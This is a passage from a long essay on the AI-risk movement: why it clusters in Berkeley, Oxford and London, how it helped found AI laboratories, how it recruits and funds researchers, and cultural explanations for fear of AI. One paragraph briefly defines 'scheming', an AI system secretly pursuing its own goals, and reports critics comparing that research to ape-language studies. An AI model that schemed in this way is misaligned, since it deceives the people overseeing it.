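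MIRI seriously considered leaving the Bay Area in 2020 and 2021. *MIRI location optimization and related topics discussion* records that the two favourites were Bellingham, in Washington state, and Peekskill, north of New York City. A commenter who worked at Open Philanthropy warned that both were too far from a major city, which would make it much harder for candidates with working partners to find two jobs. *Location Discussion Takeaways* estimated that at least 400 rationalists had lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic, with so many friendships and working relationships among them that a few could not leave without disrupting the rest. Another participant in that discussion, whose research depended on having so many people close by, doubted that they would follow MIRI within a year or two if it left.

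MIRI stayed in Berkeley, mainly because it had become unsure of its strategy and did not want to pay the large cost of moving based on a guess about its needs in two or five years. This is an example of path dependence, because the cost of leaving was enough to keep MIRI there without anyone having to show that Berkeley was the best place for it.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, did move between two established centres, though. It went from Britain to the Bay Area in 2016 and returned in 2019, according to *The SF Bay Area*, a page on the movement's own forums.

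The evidence that funders' location matters is mixed. Hassabis had to fly to San Francisco to meet Thiel, but he took the money back to London. Open Philanthropy gave Bostrom's institute £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation ever to Oxford's philosophy faculty. Donors don't insist on having their grantees nearby, but proximity probably matters more for people they have never heard of.

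### What a hub offers

Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley with five buildings and a small park behind a gate, is the movement's most elaborate venue. The New York Times describes seven bedrooms in the main building, several rooms for parties and conferences, a gym, and electric fire pits in the park, which has space for 200 people. Bloggers and commenters from rationalist websites meet there each spring, and one of the movement's main training programmes uses it in the summer. A company owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, bought the property for $16.5 million in about 2022. According to a legal complaint, the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a creator of Skype, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. A court settlement returned Bankman-Fried's share.

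Redwood Research and other safety groups have offices at 2150 Shattuck Avenue, a tower in downtown Berkeley. People who work there can get comments on an unfinished experiment over lunch, or hear about jobs before they are advertised. The London Initiative for Safe AI runs a similar shared office for small organisations and independent researchers. DeepMind and the government's institute are also in London, so a researcher can move between a charity, a company and the civil service without moving home.

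A contributor to *Say nay to the Bay as the default*, a debate among effective altruists, proposed that a place counts as a hub if any two people who live there could easily meet every week. Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart to be one hub by this standard, but Oxford and London, about an hour apart by train, arguably qualify. That would help explain why critics keep naming Oxford even though it has few of the technical jobs, because people who live there can use London's offices and attend its meetings.

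Hubs can also disappoint newcomers. *The SF Bay Area* quotes a report from a winter gathering whose theme was loneliness. Newcomers had expected a community and found a tiny number of well-connected people whose time everybody wanted. The same page cites a 2017 study of participants in workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit. Among those whom the centre judged likely to do more good as a result, 29% said they had moved to the Bay Area because of the workshop, compared with 7% of the others. This is weak evidence that moving helps, because the most committed people were probably the most likely to move, and an organisation in Berkeley may be inclined to count a move to Berkeley as progress.

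### Fear and the founding of the laboratories

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the movement helped create the AI companies, which this account has so far treated as employers that happened to be nearby. To warn people about superintelligence, the movement's members had to persuade them that it was achievable and very powerful. Some listeners were frightened and some, often for the same reason, decided to build it.

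Landau-Taylor traces these ties through three companies. DeepMind's first investor was Thiel, a MIRI donor who met DeepMind's founder at a MIRI event. Tallinn, another important donor to the rationalists, also invested early. OpenAI came out of a 2015 conference on AI safety. Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on the subject there, months before co-founding OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board. Anthropic's founders included Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario. They cited rationalist ideas about alignment when they left OpenAI, and Bankman-Fried's company soon invested $500 million in Anthropic. Until 2022, leading effective altruists invited the companies to recruit at their conferences.

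He adds that the risk was obvious at the time. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether publicity might speed up the research they feared. By his account both thought it entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. Others may remember the private conversation differently, but people certainly had this worry at the time.

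Other evidence supports him about OpenAI. In a message to Musk on 25 May 2015, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He had also praised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the risk. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, he later called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start the company. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Musk and Altman had spent weeks discussing their fears about who would control AI. Musk is suing over OpenAI's founding mission and has an interest in making it sound noble, but the email was written long before the lawsuit.

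The case is weaker for DeepMind. Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master in 1997 that he would one day build a program that would beat the best human Go player, and a friend from those years told Hodson that he already had a plan for getting into AI. This was before MIRI existed. Thiel was not frightened of the Singularity, the moment when machines rapidly outgrow human intelligence. In 2009 he said his biggest worry about it was that it would take too long to arrive. The movement gave Hassabis a stage and an introduction, and one of its donors supplied 70% of his first funding. These contributions were real, but they came more from the movement's enthusiasts and contacts than from its fear of AI.

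The usual defence, which Altman made in his email, is that someone would have built the technology anyway. This is partly persuasive, because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, said early in his career that he had built the company solely to found an AI company. If Google was always going to try, the movement can have changed only the timing and the list of competitors. But each new founder can make the same argument. OpenAI set out to be a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic to be a safer alternative to OpenAI, and each added another competitor to the race.

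Others reply that frightened founders built in some protection. According to Hodson's source, Hassabis secured an agreement before selling DeepMind that gave an ethics board control of any general AI the company created. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, after spending time at Bostrom's institute, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers of every major chatbot use it. Both sides can cite the technique as evidence, because it made the models better behaved and also much easier to sell.

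Landau-Taylor also predicts that governments, once persuaded, will spend heavily on military AI instead of slowing it down. Members of the movement answer that he misunderstands why they want delay. They want time for technical research, which accumulates from year to year, whereas he writes as if they were waiting for wiser politicians. This is a reasonable answer on present policy, but it doesn't rebut his account of the history. Landau-Taylor notes that leading members have since said they regret their part in launching the companies.

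If he is even half right, AI companies and the people who worry about AI are near each other partly because each group helped produce the other. Fear led some people to start or fund laboratories, which hired researchers to make their systems safe, and those jobs drew more worried people to San Francisco and London. The companies' safety teams are among the largest employers in the field, so much of the concentration of technical jobs comes from this loop.

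### If Martin had spent his money elsewhere

By Sandberg's figures, James Martin's money made up about 60% of the funding for Bostrom's institute between 2005 and 2016, and the institute had no other likely backer at the start. Bostrom had been writing about existential risk since 2001 and would presumably have continued without Martin's money, but as an ordinary philosopher who had to teach students and write what journals would accept.

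Without Martin's gift, the Bay Area would probably look much the same. MIRI had already moved there, had found Thiel as a donor without Oxford's help, and needed the region's programmers. Yudkowsky was planning a book on rationality in 2003, so he would probably have found readers without the blog that Oxford helped to start. Hassabis would still have come from London. Effective altruism might well have begun in Oxford anyway, since Ord had been moved by the philosopher Peter Singer's argument about distant poverty. It would have turned towards AI more slowly, although Yudkowsky and Tallinn were pushing it that way from California.

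The greatest loss might have been *Superintelligence*. It began as one chapter of a book on existential risk that Bostrom started in 2009, and he spent years on it in an office where he didn't have to teach. Without the book, Musk and Altman might have taken longer to worry about AI or to start a company. Ough guesses that the world would still have invented AI governance, but later and with fewer trained people. That seems about right, and it means chance explains why a cluster formed in Oxford far better than it explains why one formed in San Francisco.

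### What happened when the Oxford institute closed

The institute's end is a partial test of the same idea. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had around 40 staff. In 2020 the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and much of the £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy went unspent. Sandberg blames suffocating bureaucracy. His colleagues invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small, already approved grant into the institute's account.

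Former staff also blame the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior member, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm. In his 2021 resignation letter to Bostrom, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had neglected relations with the university. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded that August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

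Only part of Oxford's community scattered after the institute closed, which suggests that it didn't depend entirely on the institute. Sandberg joined a new institute in Stockholm, and dozens of former staff work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. The governance team had already left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. But Ord and several others stayed in Oxford and joined MacAskill at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and has no tie to the university. One group proposed a successor in the western hemisphere and had Berkeley in mind.

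Oxford kept many of its philosophers, but its technical researchers had been leaving for AI companies for years. Leike, for example, went to DeepMind and then OpenAI. A hub with one large employer is evidently fragile, even after two decades. The Bay Area and London each have several large employers, so they could lose any one and still keep their people.

### Why the same founders failed to spread their other ideas

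Founders, donors and offices explain where the movement gathered but not why people found its central idea convincing, as the history of Bostrom's institute shows. In its first years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of enhancing human beings, then wound most of that down after about 2010. It held a workshop in 2007 on copying human brains into computers and published a detailed plan the next year, but Sandberg concedes that the subject remains small and specialised. Drexler, the best-known thinker on the dangers of nanotechnology, was on the staff for years.

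These ideas had the same founders, the same Oxford address and some of the same donors as the fear of AI, yet none of them produced a comparable movement. Most people who come to fear AI also have not moved to a hub first. Most respondents to the LessWrong census had never been to a meetup, so spending time with people in Berkeley is not what persuaded them.

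## Recruitment, money and shared research habits

Someone who has never visited Berkeley can still read the movement's forums, take its courses and apply for its grants. Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton University, began studying these activities in 2022 with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. In their 2024 paper, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, they argue that AI safety is an epistemic community, a network of people who share convictions, standards of evidence and policy aims, and whom officials consult as experts. They also argue that the community sustains itself, because the activities that bring in members also produce its knowledge, which gives members reasons to recruit more people.

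*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies the term "epistemic community", which is not an insult, to AI researchers who campaigned over military AI and their employers' conduct, and uses it to explain why decision-makers listened to them.

Shazeda Ahmed (2023) explains in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* that her group began by listing the research, fellowships, community projects and institutions that donors were paying for, and then described what the grants had produced. They also read the movement's founding texts. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she said they began with the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's short-lived charity.

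This method finds connections well but often misses people who have none. A search that begins with an effective altruist's grants will mostly turn up work with ties to effective altruism, and will miss a safety engineer on an ordinary university salary. Ahmed acknowledges that a growing number of newcomers have no link to the founding ideas, but argues that they must still pass through institutions shaped by people who do.

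The paper came out in a special issue on AI and power. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors told Hendrix (2024) that its contributors had reviewed one another's work. Several of the papers had struggled to get published, and earlier reviewers had called some of them too negative or too sweeping. The editors saw this as pressure not to criticise computer science. They may be right, but review by sympathetic colleagues is also one of the habits critics dislike in AI safety.

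Members of the movement found the paper, and someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong. The few replies complained about long paragraphs and an unclear main point. This shows some openness to criticism but little interest in answering it.

### Online forums and career advice

A student who has just read *Superintelligence* may know nobody who wants to discuss it, but will find long arguments about it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Ahmed told Overthink that many people seemed to be looking for a place to talk about such ideas and be taken seriously. A newcomer who posts a good objection on either forum makes acquaintances and adds to the field's literature.

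The careers organisation 80,000 Hours leads people with this interest to apply for jobs. It ranks causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and it recommended AI safety partly because so few people worked on it. Ahmed thinks the field is no longer neglected because so much money is coming in.

Members discuss recruitment openly and call it field-building. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as work to grow, shape or improve AI safety "as an intellectual community". Some members also see how it could go wrong. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that anyone who recruits two people like themselves has doubled their impact. If everyone reasoned that way, nobody would do the research.

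But every young science recruits, funds and trains its own people. In 1945 the physicist Max Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, on the viruses that infect bacteria, and its students helped build molecular biology. Ahmed herself recounts that John McCarthy came up with the name "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. She says the movement uses charities, think tanks and polling as their designers intended.

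Recruitment is therefore no evidence against a field's ideas. It matters more in AI safety than it did in molecular biology because the central claim is harder to test. Delbrück's students could count the clear spots that a virus left on a dish of bacteria and find out within a day or so whether their teacher was wrong. Nobody can test experimentally whether superintelligence would kill everyone, so the field depends more on its members' willingness to disagree with each other.

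### Forecasting

Some organisations pay forecasters to predict when an AI model will reach a certain score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. Ahmed writes that if a model gets there early, some people in the field conclude that AI is advancing too fast for those trying to make it safe, and that donors should fund more safety research. According to the hosts of *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, her later view is that the community is propped up by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency".

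Student groups take part in this too. The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard wrote the questions for Metaculus' *AI Benchmarks* (2024), a series on a public forecasting site. The students asked how models would score on tests such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The series offered no prize money. The students learned about the field by writing the questions, and the answers became forecasts that others could cite.

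Forecasts have an advantage over essays because anyone can check them later. People should worry less when a model reaches a score later than forecast, just as they worry more when one reaches it early. To show that forecasting only ever adds to the alarm, someone would have to record how members of the movement react in both cases.

### Safety research

Ahmed sorts the research into four kinds. Researchers watch for abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow, try to align models with human values, protect them against rare disasters such as a crash in automated trading, and study systems in use, including their privacy, cybersecurity and bias.

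Many of them publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applicants to the Alignment Forum need more than a job in alignment. They must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. This is the clearest example of the loop that Ahmed's group describes, because researchers gain admission by producing knowledge that members value.

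David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons researchers outside universities give for not publishing at mainstream conferences. They say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write that kind of paper, and that they are too busy.

They also have a practical defence, which is that universities could not give them what they needed. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in any other field.

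Much of the work moved to companies because of the shortage of computing power. That doesn't explain why people write up their research for a members' forum, since a company or nonprofit can submit papers to a conference like anyone else. Some company researchers also say they have hardly any more access to the best models than academics do.

Publishing among friends has had drawbacks. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do, keep rediscovering existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into the animals' signs. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from one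 close-knit community had written most of the scheming papers. The critics wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously.

AI safety is less cut off from mainstream computer science than it was. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences. Safety's share of these papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,300. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study of safety experiments, collaborations and job advertisements, interprets the field differently from Ahmed. It calls AI safety a "space between fields", where people with mixed credentials connect universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. On this view, the field's vagueness is useful because it helps people from these institutions work together.

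### Prize competitions

Donors have offered prize pools of up to $1 million for papers or code that address problems in AI safety. Ahmed's group noticed that organisers increasingly held these contests at academic computer science conferences to bring the subject into the mainstream. SafeBench, a 2024 competition listed on the EA Forum, had $250,000 in prizes. A prize can persuade a doctoral student with no ties to the movement to spend a few weeks on one of its problems. The movement gains a paper or test, and perhaps another researcher.

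*Amplify Rohin's Prediction on AGI Researchers*, a much smaller contest, offered $200 for a forum comment that would change the safety researcher Rohin Shah's thinking about one of his forecasts. He scored each comment from 0 to 5 for its influence on him. A weighted draw picked the winner, so a comment that scored 5 was five times as likely to win as one that scored 1. The organisers wanted to learn whether a crowd could do some of an expert's thinking for him.

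Donors have also paid for challenges to their own views. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, held a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries and a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a tournament about existential risks. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* puts the main prizes at $225,000, shared among six entries. A group that wanted only to confirm its beliefs would be unlikely to do this. But the donor chose which challenges won, and the prizes were tiny compared with its grants, which since January 2024 have included more than $205 million for work on "navigating transformative AI".

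### From a student group to a job

A second-year computer science student at Oxford might read a worrying article about AI. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory for newcomers, would lead her to the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, where students and researchers run programmes in technical and policy work. She could walk to the meetings, whereas a student with the same interests in a town without a group would have to begin online, with no one to talk to in person afterwards.

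Next she takes an introductory course, perhaps from BlueDot Impact, which teaches online and has an invitation-only community for former students. Where she lives matters least at this stage, because anyone with good English, a decent internet connection and some free evenings can take part.

She then applies for a fellowship in Berkeley or London with MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced researchers. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer describes admission as nearly as competitive as Harvard's, which is roughly one applicant in 25. Fellows must also spend months in one of these two expensive places, which is easier for a single 22-year-old from Oxford than for a parent in Lagos who would need a visa.

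After the fellowship she needs money to continue her project. Federal agencies in the United States have funded little alignment research, so she will probably turn to donors who share the movement's concerns, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers. In *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a fund manager guessed that he and his colleagues made explicit cost-benefit estimates for 5% to 20% of grants. They judge the rest in other ways, and an applicant whose mentor they know and trust presumably has an advantage. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that he had to vet a "random person from the internet", and that taking someone he already knew was much easier.

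Grants reach people outside this circle too. The FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and Ahmed told Hendrix that the professors thought of it as just another grant. She thinks such grants can spread the movement's priorities among people who haven't asked where the money comes from. She also reports forum posts that advised people to play down a project's links to effective altruism. If that was common, it is a good reason to require disclosure, as people now expect for tobacco-funded research. But the professors don't fit her wider argument well, because they took the money without joining the community.

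Finally the student looks for a job in a still tiny profession. If she stays on for a doctorate, she will earn roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Ahmed mentions pay of perhaps $400,000 for alignment work at Anthropic. A nonprofit would give her more freedom than a company but probably less security, since even the field's shared spaces depend on donations. Mox, a San Francisco centre that hosts fellowships and offices, was trying to raise $450,000 for 2026, according to Manifund.

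Most of her colleagues, friends and referees now take the risk of extinction seriously. She was already worried before she joined the group, so this doesn't mean they talked her into it.

### How separate the safety and ethics researchers are

If the community keeps to itself, its members should mostly write papers with each other. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for this pattern in papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and a language model to narrow 102,329 papers to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They gave each author a score based on the share of safety words among the keywords in that author's papers, then mapped co-authorships among the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers. They left out citations because a citation is a noisier sign of contact than a joint paper.

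In one study of AI safety and ethics researchers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two people in the same field. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with one another, and ethics researchers had 68.2%. The fields are about equally large, so roughly half of all links would fall within a field if people chose co-authors without regard to field.

The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the separation, though. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had published on both sides or in between. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation includes only two kinds of author, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. The method also creates some of the similarity between co-authors. Two people who write a safety paper together both get its safety score, so they would tend to look alike even if nobody preferred to work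 with their own side.

Roytburg and Miller's other measures show a smaller gap. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a small elite, because 88.1% of the shortest chains pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. But the figure was 86.4% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of that dependence arises because a few people in any research network write with many others.

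The two fields are partly separate, and ethics researchers keep to themselves almost as much as safety researchers do. We can learn little from this about the AI-risk movement in particular, because many people who write about the security of AI systems have no opinion on extinction, and the study left out the forum posts in which members of the movement talk to each other. Under the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, there would be no boundary between the two fields to measure.

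Researchers who write separately may still study the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and present harm, while safety researchers wrote more about risks from AI's future abilities. Both groups worried about transparency, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance.

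Silva sees a deeper division. Only 11% of the safety papers in that study mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and just 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. But the language models had to put each paper in a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost always have counted as ethics. This objection applies less to the finding that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, which suggests that the field seldom studies the people who use AI.

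Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said the two camps had similar goals but found it hard to meet the right people and learn each other's methods. They liked conferences that invited both camps, but one of them complained that even there "the safety groups have money and presence".

### The argument over insularity

Many members agree that the movement is too inward-looking. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts what mistakes the AI safety community had made, and encouraged them to give their own views instead of deferring to others. According to Transformer, their main complaints were that the community relied too much on theoretical arguments and was too insular. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders have trouble trusting the movement's stated motives because people who only wanted power might act similarly.

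Transformer has published two essays on the subject, the second in April 2026. The magazine's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the movement's best-known donor, which helped create the community the essays criticise. The first essay argues that when donors and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, they can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can dominate everyone's priorities. It also concedes that closeness is efficient, and that the field had few outside allies for most of its first decade. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said academics used to be as suspicious of people in the field as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

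*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would share their materials publicly and disclose the results of hostile tests. Outsiders could then check claims that now depend on trust and reputation, without members having to change their social circles. The code answers Ahmed's criticism better than the argument that every young science behaves this way, because it would make members' claims easier to disprove.

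The second essay, on politics, argues that for years the movement relied on private meetings with officials and executives, and that industry lobbyists and populists have since filled the gap it left in public debate. The commentator Anton Leicht doesn't want a mass movement. He fears that a campaign against everything people dislike about AI would drop the issue of extinction, and that a badly run campaign would damage the movement's credibility as a source of expertise. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, answers that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that whoever turns up in large numbers will shape them.

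The Seismic Foundation's 2025 poll gives Leicht some support, since extinction came last among the public's worries about AI. It also supports McCoy, because a cause with so few voters of its own needs allies. A poll can't settle their main disagreement, which is whether those allies would let the movement keep its central demand.

### Supporters outside the hubs

Some members are acting without waiting for the argument to be settled. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, co-founded the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make videos about AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. He says he could explain the danger to his parents, and that experts make it obscure because they see talking to ordinary people as a nuisance. One of the fellows, Michaël Trazzi, organised the March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office.

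A reader who replied to the first essay in Transformer put the problem down to lack of practice. The reader argued that researchers who talk mostly to each other publish raw technical papers and appeal to billions of future lives, with few human stories. One way around this is to pay people who already have an audience, as ControlAI has done. But nobody has shown how many viewers remember the argument a month later, and the British trial in which extinction moved people least suggests that many will do nothing about it.

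Even the movement's founders, Yudkowsky and Soares, have changed their approach. They had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, but they wrote their book for a general audience, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at their offices in Berkeley.

Outreach can also bring in people the usual path would not have reached. John Sherman, a television and video producer in Baltimore, says he knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*. He now runs a nonprofit, GuardRail Now, that explains the risk of extinction to people without technical training.

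## The explanation from culture

The fear of AI may have spread further than the other ideas from Nick Bostrom's institute because many people already half expected machines to turn on their makers. Writers who trace the fear to culture in this way doubt that building AI is enough to make people afraid of it, and they point to countries that built clever machines without alarm.

### Japan and its robots

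The critic William Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna, uses Japan as his example. Japanese children grew up with Astro Boy, a heroic robot boy, and Japanese factories held Shinto ceremonies to welcome new robots. If people could fill their factories with robots and feel so at ease, then making robots doesn't automatically cause fear. Benzon calls this evidence anecdotal.

Some history supports his view. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason. American and British officials responded with programmes of their own, but they were afraid of losing an industry, not of extinction.

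In *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, Joi Ito (2018), then director of the MIT Media Lab, attributes the difference to religion and slavery. In Shinto, spirits live in everything, including rocks, tools and empty spaces, so humans are not especially special and a lifelike robot does not seem like an impostor. Ito remembers a professor in the late 1980s showing a picture of a Japanese factory robot that wore a cap, had a name and was regarded as a colleague. Jews and Christians, by contrast, traditionally set humanity above the rest of nature. Western slave owners also feared that the people they oppressed would overthrow them. Ito speculates that this fear may be "almost uniquely Judeo-Christian" and may feed the fear of robots.

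The word "robot" gives the guess some support. It comes from the Czech word for the forced labour of serfs, and Karel Čapek introduced it in his 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rise up and destroy humanity. But Czech serfs were not plantation slaves, so the image of a workers' revolt doesn't depend on the industrial-scale slavery Ito has in mind.

His account of Japan is less reliable. He calls Shinto the official national religion, but the 1947 constitution forbids the state to have one. He cites the animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion* as an example of Japanese enthusiasm for machines, but it takes place fifteen years after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity. In the original *Godzilla* film, nuclear tests wake the monster, so Japanese audiences have had plenty of stories about technology that ends in ruin.

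Scholars disagree about Japan too. In a paper summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Naho Kitano traces the country's ease with robots to a belief that technology has a soul. The summary adds that Japanese people assume designers will make robots respect society's values anyway, which sounds more like trust in engineers than religion. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) repeats the explanation from Shinto and Astro Boy, but also reports an objection from people who have done fieldwork. They say most Japanese families were unwilling to use the robots that designers offered as carers for the elderly, because they preferred human touch.

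A survey found the reverse of what Ito would predict. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space*, showed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese people a picture of a street-cleaning robot about a metre long. On a scale from 1 to 7, the Japanese respondents reported more fear (2.8 against 2.2) and a stronger sense of physical threat (3.3 against 2.5). They were also slightly less willing to accept such robots in their city (5.4 against 5.7), and had less experience with robots.

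Some of this gap may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Psychologists have often found that Japanese respondents avoid the ends of a scale, and on almost every attitude where the two groups clearly differed, the Japanese average was nearer the middle. So the survey is weak evidence that Japanese people fear robots more than Germans do, and no evidence that they fear them less. People's feelings about a robot street cleaner are also a poor guide to whether they expect superintelligence to kill them.

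Culture does seem to affect what people hope for. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) surveyed European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people, and found that African Americans' preferences combined features of the other two groups' ideals. The two American groups wanted different things from AI despite having the same technology companies and much the same films, so "the West" is probably too large a unit for a cultural theory.

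### The company as a model for AI

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's variant of the paperclip story, in which an AI told to pick strawberries covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd. Chiang argues that many technologists do not, because they already know something that behaves this way. Technology start-ups want to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and reach a monopoly.

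Chiang's comparison depends on what he calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's present course is a good idea. The strawberry picker is clever enough to outwit humanity but lacks insight. Companies lack it too, he says. The people in charge could ask the question, but the market doesn't reward them for it. He thinks a superintelligence might just as plausibly be a kindly genie, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems nobody else could follow. In his view, Silicon Valley imagines "no-holds-barred capitalism" because that is what it knows. Benzon quoted the essay years later in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022).

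Unlike many critics, Chiang doesn't accuse anyone of insincerity. He rejects the idea that technology companies spread the fear to distract people from what they do with users' data. If that were the plan, he says, Mark Zuckerberg ought to be issuing the loudest warnings, but Zuckerberg is fairly complacent about AI.

Scott Alexander replied a few weeks later in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts that a company and a superintelligence could both pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value, but he doesn't see how this likeness makes the AI less dangerous. He notes that stars resemble fusion power plants, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. As a psychiatrist, he is also wary of diagnosing projection, the habit of seeing one's own faults in others, because anyone who looks for such resemblances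 will find them. He illustrates this with a mock diagnosis in which famous physicists invented black holes because they themselves suck up funding that should have gone to the humanities.

Alexander also says Chiang has the history wrong, because the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley adopted it later. Neither man had made his career running a ruthless start-up. The dates also support Alexander, since both men had taken up the subject before Yudkowsky's institute moved to the Bay Area.

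This doesn't quite answer Chiang, who was asking why technologists believe the theory, not who thought of it. Zuckerberg is a bigger problem for him. Chiang uses him as evidence against the distraction theory, but he is also evidence against Chiang's own theory. If running a ruthless company led people to imagine ruthless machines, Zuckerberg should be frightened, and he isn't. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has funded start-ups for decades, thinks AI will be enormously beneficial. The technologists who do worry may have learned something from their work, because anyone who has watched a company chase one number and neglect everything else has seen a small version of the problem.

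### Counterculture and IQ

Benzon later compared the AI-risk movement with California's counterculture of the 1960s, another group of mostly young people who thought their society had its priorities badly wrong. This comparison suits the Bay Area better than Ito's does, because San Francisco and Berkeley were also centres of the counterculture. Hippies and programmers also had some direct links. For example, Stewart Brand, who started the *Whole Earth Catalog* for people living on communes, co-founded the WELL, one of the first online communities, near San Francisco in 1985.

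The cultural explanation works much less well for Oxford. The hippies distrusted large companies and the government, whereas many members of the AI-risk movement want to work for one or the other. Shared houses and big hopes for the future are common among young people who can't afford San Francisco rents, so they don't show that one movement grew out of the other.

More specifically, Benzon argues that the movement treats intelligence as a single number. People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together, so psychologists can summarise them fairly well with one figure, such as an IQ. It is easy to extend this to a scale that runs from a mouse through an average person to Einstein and on to a machine far above him, which would outdo us at everything because it had more of the same quantity. The scale would mean little if intelligence is a collection of separate skills, because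 a machine might then be brilliant at some and hopeless at others.

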